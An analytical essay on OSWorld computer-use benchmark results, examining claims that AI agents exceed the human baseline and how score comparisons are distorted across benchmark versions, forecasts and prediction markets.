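The first officially verified score above the human baseline of 72.36% dates from December 2025. The Agent S3 framework scored 72.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, according to the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces. It chose from ten attempts at each task, so this is not a fair comparison with the students.

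The best-known claim came in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0%, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A footnote cites the original OSWorld paper for the human figure. In the same announcement, OpenAI also reported a revised score of 74.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which moved that model from below the human baseline to above it.

Scores then rose quickly. By 7 August 2026, the official leaderboard had 15 entries above the human baseline of 72.36%. The highest score was 90.2%, from an agentic framework by the company Intelligence Indeed, and the best single model, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0%. In September, Aggarwal and colleagues listed scores from 78.7% to 86.1% for four recent models and called these scores "far above" the human reference of 72.4%.

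### Correcting only one side

XLANG Lab's repairs would probably raise human scores too, so comparing agents' scores on the repaired benchmark with human scores on the original overstates how well agents perform relative to people.

The invented error rates from the earlier example give an idea of how large this effect could be. With the rates before the repair (5% broken tasks, 10% false rejections and 3% false acceptances), a human score of 72.4% would imply a true success rate of

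(0.724 / 0.95 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.842, or about 84%.

With the rates after the repair (2% false rejections and 1% false acceptances), the same students would score

0.842 × 0.98 + 0.158 × 0.01 = 0.826, or about 83%.

The table compares agents' scores with both human figures. The last column is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these error rates for people.

| Agent | Score on OSWorld-Verified | Compared with 72.4% | Compared with the illustrative 82.6% |
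|---|---|---|---|
| CoACT-1 (July 2025) | 60.8% | −11.6 | −21.8 |
| Agent S3, ten attempts (December 2025) | 72.6% | +0.2 | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 75.0% | +2.6 | −7.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | 86.0% | +13.6 | +3.4 |
| Intelligence Indeed's framework (July 2026) | 90.2% | +17.8 | +7.6 |

At these rates, GPT-5.4 would still be well behind people, and Claude Fable 5 would be slightly ahead. CoACT-1's share of "human capability" would fall from 84.4% to about 74%.

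The result for GPT-5.4 depends heavily on how Xie and colleagues graded the students. If a person graded their work without mistakes, only the broken tasks lowered their score. Their true success rate would then be 72.4 / 0.95, or 76.2%, and they would score 74.9% with the repaired checkers, level with GPT-5.4.

Estimates based on measurements of agents also put the corrected human score above 75%. If the students' failures included the same shares of false rejections and broken tasks that Dong and colleagues found on OSWorld-Verified, their corrected score would be 77.0%. If the repair had helped the students as much as it appeared to help GTA1, the agent that gained most in the July 2025 rerun, they would have scored 80.3%.

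Both estimates could be too high or too low. The original tasks had more faults than the repaired ones that Dong and colleagues studied, which would make the students' correction larger. But the students worked on the tasks before the benchmark's release in April 2024, when websites had had less time to change, so many of the faults that XLANG Lab repaired in 2025 may not have existed yet.

### Whether GPT-5.4's lead could be chance

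GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points amounts to about nine tasks. If the agent and the students are treated as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.750 × 0.250 / 361 + 0.724 × 0.276 / 369) = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The 95% margin is nearly twice that, about 6.4 points in either direction. A lead of 2.6 points is well within it.

Comparing the results task by task could be more precise, because the agent and the students attempted largely the same tasks. By McNemar's test, described earlier, a nine-task lead would be hard to attribute to chance only if there were no more than about 20 tasks that one side passed and the other failed. If the students' failures were unrelated to the agent's, there would be about 140 such tasks.

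The true number is probably in between, but unlikely to be as low as 20. Xie and colleagues found that people and agents had trouble with different tasks. In 2024, for example, agents were better at forcing a program to close, which takes one command, while people were better at erasing highlights in a document.

The human and model scores may also cover slightly different sets of tasks. The human score covers all 369, whereas testers often leave out the eight Google Drive tasks. If the students failed all eight, their score on the other 361 would be 74.0%, and GPT-5.4's lead would shrink to one point. If they passed all eight, their score would be 71.7%.

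These margins do not account for differences between people. If only a few students took part, one unusually careful or careless student could have changed the human score by several points.

### The case that agents are now ahead

The objections to OpenAI's March 2026 claim are weaker against the later scores. To match Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on 369 tasks, people would have to complete about 317, or 50 more than the students did. Benchmark errors would have to account for almost half of the students' 102 failures to close that gap, and about two thirds to match 90.2%. Both shares are well above the 17.5% that Dong and colleagues found, and above the top of the interval around it.

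Chance doesn't explain such leads over the 2024 figure either. Claude Fable 5's 13.6-point lead is more than twice the margin of error. But its lead over the illustrative 82.6% would be 3.4 points, which could again be due to chance.

The August 2026 leaders have therefore very probably overtaken the students that Xie and colleagues tested, even allowing for the faults in the original tasks. It is less clear whether they have overtaken people who know the software. An accountant who uses spreadsheets daily should complete many of the LibreOffice tasks faster and more accurately than a student new to the program. Experience should also help with the infeasible tasks, because someone who knows GIMP well is more likely to recognise that it lacks a feature.

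Skilled people might score 82.2%, by a rough estimate. This assumes that they would complete the tasks that took over three minutes as often as the students completed those that took one to three minutes, and would do no better than the students on the rest. The estimate does not correct for faulty checkers. Some of the long tasks may also have taken long because they were broken, and skill would not help with those.

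The students' results are only weak evidence that unfamiliar software was their main problem. They did slightly better with VS Code and GIMP than with Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird, although most students have used a web browser far more than an image editor. This could be because live websites caused trouble, or because computer science students often know VS Code.

Agents also had preparation that the students lacked. XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success in July 2025 mainly to training on large numbers of recorded human work sessions. This training makes people with experience of the software a more natural comparison than beginners, though it doesn't make the agents' abilities any less useful.

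### Human data for OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* estimates how long its tasks would take a skilled user but doesn't report a human success rate. Two annotators recorded an estimated time for each task, which was more than an hour for 69.6% of the tasks.

Before release, two people completed each task in trials that *OSWorld 2.0* describes as a quality check. The designers revised or removed tasks that failed the check. The trials show that people can do the tasks, but they don't establish a human success rate of 100%, because they don't measure how often a skilled person would get everything right on a first attempt.

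The missing figure matters because the main score counts only tasks completed in full, and each task has 27 checkpoints on average. Suppose that a careful person meets each checkpoint 98% of the time and that mistakes at different checkpoints are unrelated. The chance of meeting all 27 is

0.98²⁷ = 0.58.

Even this person would complete only 58% of the tasks, though the share would be higher in practice because one mistake often affects several checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% in mid-2026 is probably far below what skilled people would score, but nobody knows by how much.

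The times can still help show whether the same tasks are easy for people and agents. *OSWorld 2.0* calls a task easy for people if it takes them less than half an hour, and easy for agents if five models earn an average partial score above 70%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 30%. One example is closing a pop-up that moves around the screen. A person follows it with the mouse, while an agent clicks where it was in the last screenshot.

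Agents have improved since then. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.9% on 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, counting partial credit. They write in their abstract that agents have surpassed human performance on many benchmarks, "including difficult long-horizon tasks". No one has measured a human success rate on OSWorld 2.0, so its results can't yet support that claim.

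### What a fair human baseline would require

For a fair comparison, people and agents would need to attempt the same version of the same tasks, at about the same time so that changes to websites affect both. They would also need the same information. Agents usually receive standing instructions that contain the computer's password and say that the agent may declare a task impossible. A human participant who doesn't know that giving up can be the right answer might spend 15 minutes looking for a feature that doesn't exist.

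The same checkers should grade people and agents, but that alone would not be enough, because the two may use different methods and a checker may reject one method more often. Reviewers who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work should then inspect passes as well as failures.

The testers should include both beginners and regular users of the software, scored separately so that "human-level" can refer to a specific kind of person. Several people from each group should attempt each task, so that one person's poor performance doesn't decide the result. Nobody should do too many tasks in the same program, because a beginner who has finished 50 spreadsheet tasks is no longer a beginner. If each person gets one attempt, the comparison should use agents' scores from single attempts, not the best of ten.

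Researchers should also publish the human results for each task. Many studies use only part of OSWorld, such as the 295 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues kept, and nobody can calculate how people did on those 295 from the overall human score of 72.36% and a few group averages. Results for each task would also make it possible to compare people and agents on the same tasks with McNemar's test. If researchers saved the final state of each person's machine, they could re-score the human attempts whenever the maintainers correct a checker.

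Measuring human performance would take a modest amount of time. If a task takes a person five minutes on average, one pass through 361 tasks takes about 30 hours. Having ten people do each task would take about 300 hours, less than XLANG Lab spent checking the tasks before OSWorld's first release.

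## Comparing scores over time when the benchmark changes

Claims about how fast agents are improving have the same weakness as claims about human-level performance, because the scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. People call both the 2024 tasks and the repaired ones "OSWorld", so a chart of the best scores over time can start with scores on the original tasks and end with scores on the repaired ones.

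### What a joined chart mixes together

In mid-July 2025, the best score on the original OSWorld tasks was 45.2%, according to the blog post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025). GTA1 with OpenAI's o3 achieved that score. About two weeks later, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, and reported 60.8% for CoACT-1. Comparing these scores directly gives a gain of 15.6 points in two weeks. But GTA1 with o3 scored 53.1% on OSWorld-Verified, so about half of the gain (7.9 points) appeared without a better agent. Only the remaining 7.7 points, the gap between CoACT-1 and GTA1 on the same version, could reflect a better agent.

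GTA1's extra points may well reflect correct work. If a repaired checker accepts correct work that the old one rejected, the new score is more accurate. But a line drawn from the old score to the new one still overstates the agents' progress, because the rise includes the effect of XLANG Lab's repairs.

Leaving a benchmark alone creates the opposite error, because websites keep changing and breaking tasks. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks that work, and the share of broken tasks rises from 2% to 6% in a year. If the checkers make no mistakes, the agent's score falls from 78.4% to 75.2% although the agent is the same. A new agent would have to complete 83.4% of the working tasks to match last year's score, so a real improvement of 3.4 points would look like no progress.

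A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* expected this decay to be severe and suggested that OSWorld scores might level off at around 70%. Website changes alone are unlikely to have that effect, because even if all 74 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues excluded for possibly depending on live services stopped working, an agent could still pass the other 295, or 80%. Agents have since reached 90.2% on the repaired version, but developers now rarely publish scores on the 2024 version, so the highest score agents can reach on it is unknown.

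### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 rely heavily on extrapolating trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In a footnote, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator at the time and 70% for a typical skilled non-expert. One of its authors later explained that "mid-2025" meant the end of August and admitted that the scenario had not made this clear.

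When the authors made the forecast, OSWorld had only one version. XLANG Lab replaced it a month before the deadline, and most of the later evidence comes from the replacement:

| Date in 2025 | Agent | Version | Score | Compared with 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mid-July | GTA1 with o3 | original | 45.2% | −19.8 |
| 28 July | CoACT-1 | OSWorld-Verified | 60.8% | −4.2 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 61.4% | −3.6 |
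| 3 October | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | OSWorld-Verified | 69.9% | +4.9 |

In October, the blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecast accurate but about a month late. A reader, Aaron Staley, objected that the forecast referred to the original benchmark. The author acknowledged the mistake but argued that the versions were interchangeable because XLANG Lab had fixed bugs rather than designed a new test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score had risen about eight points while Operator's had fallen about seven, and skilled people scored around 70% on both.

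Staley estimated that the best agent would have scored about 55.6% on the original tasks. This appears to come from subtracting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 7.8 points from a newer agent's score on the repaired ones. *AI 2027* had predicted a rise of 27 points in five months, or 5.4 points a month. By Staley's estimate, scores had risen by 17.6 points in six months, or 2.9 a month, which is 46% slower. The same calculation gives very different results with other scores:

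| Best score assumed for early October | Monthly rise since April | Share of the predicted pace |
|---|---|---|
| 55.6%, Staley's estimate for the original tasks | 2.9 points | 54% |
| 61.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9 points | 72% |
| 69.9%, Agent S3 with ten attempts | 5.3 points | 98% |

Neither side had a sound way to convert scores. One agent's score rose between the two versions and another's fell, but that does not make the versions interchangeable, because it does not show which shift would apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staley was also right to doubt that anyone had measured people on the repaired tasks. But assuming that every agent's score would shift as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did is no better justified than treating the versions as interchangeable. After looking at GTA1's results on both versions, Staley withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted.

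If we convert the forecast instead of the scores, the result depends heavily on which agent's score change we use. GTA1 gained 7.9 points from the repair, which would raise the forecast from 65% on the original to 72.9% on OSWorld-Verified. Agent S3 was still just short of that in December 2025, at 72.6%. Using the 7.6 points that OpenAI's agent lost would instead lower the forecast to 57.4%, which CoACT-1 passed a month before the deadline.

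Nobody formally settled the dispute. A commenter who returned to *Checking in on AI-2027* eight months later called the 65% target "basically confirmed, just late", but also found that benchmark revisions had made such comparisons harder to trust. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace its forecasters had predicted, but gave no separate verdict on OSWorld.

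### The prediction market and the survey

Traders on Manifold bet play money on a similar question about the best OSWorld score by the end of 2025. The market copied its question from an AI Digest forecasting survey and was to be decided by that survey's results. Its rules did not specify which version of the benchmark counted.

After the repair, the trader Josh You argued on the prediction market site Manifold that OSWorld-Verified results should not count, because they were not measured to the same standard as earlier scores. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, agreed that the original benchmark should decide the question. He planned to ask OSWorld's creators for a score on it and, if they had none, to estimate one or cancel the market. Josh You replied that perhaps nobody would bother to run the old version any more.

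AI Digest used a result of about 72.5%, and the market paid out on the 70% to 80% range in January 2026. The figure matches Agent S3's December result on the repaired tasks. Converting it to the original version would have given 64.7% using GTA1's score change between versions, or 80.2% using OpenAI's, so three different ranges could have won.

The market's rules also excluded scores that count a task as passed if any of several attempts passes, because people in the original study apparently had only one attempt. Agent S3 made ten attempts per task, but one trader reasonably argued that it still qualified because it chose its answer without seeing the checker's results.

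Epoch AI reviewed the survey's results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The best OSWorld score was 24.5% when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. The review's table gives the outcome as 72.6%, which Epoch AI corrected from 66.3% after publication, but the appendix still uses the old figure. Both the main text and the appendix describe the median forecast as fairly close, though that description fits less well now that the correction has doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

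The review warns that OSWorld's continuous updates make its scores hard to compare over time, but its table presents 24.5% on the original tasks and 72.6% on the repaired ones as a single series. Mixing the versions matters little for the survey's broad finding, because agents still improved by 40 to 56 points in a year if the repair shifted scores by anything between −7.6 and +7.9 points. The version matters much more for judging whether forecasters missed by six points or twelve, or by one month or four.

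Participants could also give a range they considered 80% likely to contain the result. For OSWorld, 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges contained it. Many forecasters had therefore allowed for a wide spread of outcomes, but they could not have accounted for a repair whose size nobody had measured.

### Whether to freeze or repair a benchmark

Epoch AI praises XLANG Lab's effort to correct errors, but considers continuous editing highly unusual for a benchmark, which is supposed to stay fixed. If an edit makes an impossible task possible, later agents score higher than earlier ones of equal ability. Since July 2025, the maintainers have changed about another 10% of the instructions without renaming the benchmark, so two scores labelled "OSWorld-Verified" can also come from different tasks.

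XLANG Lab argued for repairing the benchmark largely because testers had been fixing tasks privately. The tasks in the official repository nominally stayed the same, but the versions people used increasingly differed from one another. On the project page, Xie and colleagues ask anyone who runs the latest version to compare their results with the new scores, not the old ones.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI objects to changes that readers of the scores cannot see, and XLANG Lab has much the same complaint about private fixes. Numbered releases would address both. The maintainers would publish version 1.1, leave it unchanged, and collect further repairs for version 1.2. A score on 1.1 would then refer to one fixed set of instructions, files and checkers, and testers would have less reason to repair their own copies if they knew another release was coming.

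Terminal-Bench already works like this, even though its tasks are continuously updated. Snorkel AI, which hosts the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, keeps separate leaderboards for Terminal-Bench 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1, so the update seems to have had little effect on this model's score. The best score on 3.0 is 42.7%, but it comes from an older model, so the gap between it and the later scores isn't evidence of how the tasks changed.

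However, freezing a benchmark's files does not stop the live websites it uses from changing. A frozen OSWorld would still send agents to TripAdvisor, and its hotel task would still break when the site changed. XLANG Lab recommends that future benchmarks automatically detect when a task stops working, which would help here. Maintainers could publish a dated list of broken tasks for each release without changing the release itself. Testers who had saved a verdict for every task could then remove the broken ones from both old and new results.

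A frozen release also keeps its known mistakes, so the median-price task would keep rejecting the right number until the next version. An error that stays the same affects each year's agents in a similar way, which limits the harm to comparisons over time. The problem is more serious near the top of the scale, where these errors may cause most of the remaining failures.

A remaining difficulty is that people stop running old versions, as You predicted for OSWorld. Each new release then ends the previous series of scores, and frequent releases would leave many short series that nobody could connect. Numbering versions therefore works best if releases are rare and the maintainers test some agents on both the old and new versions.

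Forecasters have started to prepare for such changes. A later Manifold market lets traders bet on when an agent will reach 95% on OSWorld-Verified, and it is cancelled if the maintainers substantially modify the benchmark. This avoids disputes about how to convert scores between versions, but traders could still disagree about whether edits to 10% of the instructions are "substantial". A rule that named a release number would avoid both problems.

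### How to join two versions

To connect two versions, researchers need agents that have attempted both. For each agent, the shift is its new score minus its old one. If n agents have an average shift of m, and the shifts have a standard deviation of s, the estimate for another agent is

new score ≈ old score + m, with a margin of t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For a 95% margin, the factor t is close to 2 with many agents but 2.57 with only six. The 1 under the square root accounts for differences between agents, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the average.

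Six agents have scores on both versions of OSWorld under the same step limit. If each counts once, at its highest matching limit, their shifts are +7.9, +7.6, +4.4, +1.2, +0.5 and −1.3 points. This leaves out UI-TARS-1.5, whose two scores may belong to different models. The average shift is 3.4 points and the standard deviation is 3.9, so the margin for another agent is

2.57 × 3.9 × √(1 + 1/6) = 10.7 points (using unrounded figures).

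A score of 65% on the original benchmark would then correspond to 68.4% on OSWorld-Verified, with a 95% range from about 58% to 79%. CoACT-1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Agent S3 all scored within that range in 2025, so this evidence is not enough to tell whether agents met the *AI 2027* forecast on time.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. None of the six agents scored above 45.2% on the original tasks, so applying their average shift to a score of 65% assumes that stronger agents gain no more than weaker ones. If the old faults mostly caused checkers to reject correct work, stronger agents should gain more. The six shifts also include the effects of any changes to harnesses and machines.

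A chart should keep the versions as separate lines when the shifts in agents' scores between versions vary more than chance would explain. The chance difference between two single runs of the same agent typically has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the shifts between OSWorld's versions vary by nearly three times as much. The chart could still show the six agents on both lines so readers can see how much each agent's score changed.

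A better comparison would include agents ranging from weak to very strong, and researchers would have to run it when the new version comes out. If they ran the 2024 tasks today, the websites would have changed for two more years since agents earned their original scores, so the estimated shift would include decay that did not affect those scores.

### Restricting the comparison to stable tasks

Researchers can avoid estimating a shift in scores by comparing agents only on tasks that have not changed. The 295 OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues kept for *CUA-SPEEDRUN* are a good starting point, because all three reviewers agreed that none requires a live public service. Tasks that only download a fixed file during setup could stay.

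The subset avoids most of the problems caused by websites, but XLANG Lab also repaired offline tasks, such as those about spreadsheets and document spacing. A comparison between 2024 and 2026 would therefore need offline tasks whose instructions, files and checkers have not changed. Someone could find these by comparing the two versions in OSWorld's public repository, though any files stored elsewhere would need a separate check.

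Old results can be compared with new ones on a reduced set of tasks only if testers saved the result for each task. An overall score on 369 tasks can't be converted into a score on the 295 that remain after 74 are excluded. If an agent passed 60% of all the tasks but only 40% of the excluded ones, it would have passed 65% of the rest. Comparing its old score of 60% with a newer agent's 65% on the subset would suggest a five-point improvement, even though both agents passed the same share of those 295 tasks.

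The subset of stable tasks also measures a narrower range of skills, because it leaves out most web browsing. An agent that has become much better at handling real websites would show little of that improvement on it. A joined series with a wide margin of error may therefore be more informative than a precise series from the subset for a chart of general computer use. The stable tasks are clearly preferable for a question such as whether agents have become better at office software.

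Aggarwal and colleagues also selected 50 of the 295 tasks as a short test that takes about 85% less time. They chose the tasks whose pattern of scores across nine agents best matched the full set, and checked the method by leaving out one agent at a time. Scores on the 50 tasks differed from those on all 295 by 2.2 points on average. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the average error was over four points, so the low figure for 50 may be partly luck. An error of two to four points is as large as the average shift in scores between OSWorld's versions, so the short test is a poor way to link them. The researchers note that the selection may need rechecking as agents improve.

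### Why OSWorld 2.0 needs its own series

Scores on OSWorld-Verified can't be converted to scores on OSWorld 2.0, which Epoch AI describes as a separate, harder benchmark. Agents take more than 250 steps on the average OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first OSWorld, and the success rate counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so plotting the two as one series would show a large drop even though the model is the same.

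Claude Sonnet 4.6 drops by almost exactly the same amount, from 72.1% to 9.3%, but this is a coincidence. Subtracting 63 points from every score would give an agent that scored 50% on OSWorld-Verified a score of −13%. Even a better formula wouldn't mean much, because the tasks are too different.

A new series should also keep to one metric. The usual choice is the share of tasks completed in full within 500 steps. These are some of the results on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in early December 2026:

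| Agent | Completed in full | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry at maximum effort | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry at maximum effort | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in mid-2026, around the time of the benchmark's release. The top score has since more than doubled, rising 23.7 points in a little over five months, or about 4.5 points a month. The entries are undated, so they don't show whether the rise was steady.

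Even this series appears to leave some tasks out of a score. A single run on 108 tasks cannot produce a score of 44.33%, since 47 completed tasks would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. The figure matches 43 out of 97, which suggests that 11 tasks had no valid result. Counting those 11 as failures would lower the score to 39.8% and the rise since mid-2026 to about 19 points.

The leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, with full-completion scores 12.9 points apart and no explanation of the difference. Both entries have the same label for how the agent sends its actions, but they could come from different harnesses, different sets of valid tasks or a revision of the benchmark. If the lower entry is more comparable with the mid-2026 results, Claude Opus 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by about 11 points instead of 24. Muse Spark 1.3, which has only one entry, would then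 hold the top score, and the rise in the top score would still be almost 19 points.

Mixing metrics would distort the trend far more. GPT-6 Astra's 76.9%, from the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, is a partial score on 52 selected tasks, so placing it after Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6% would show a false jump of 56 points. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with 500 steps but only 4.6% with 150. The leaderboard has no entries yet for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agents may score higher than 44.3%.
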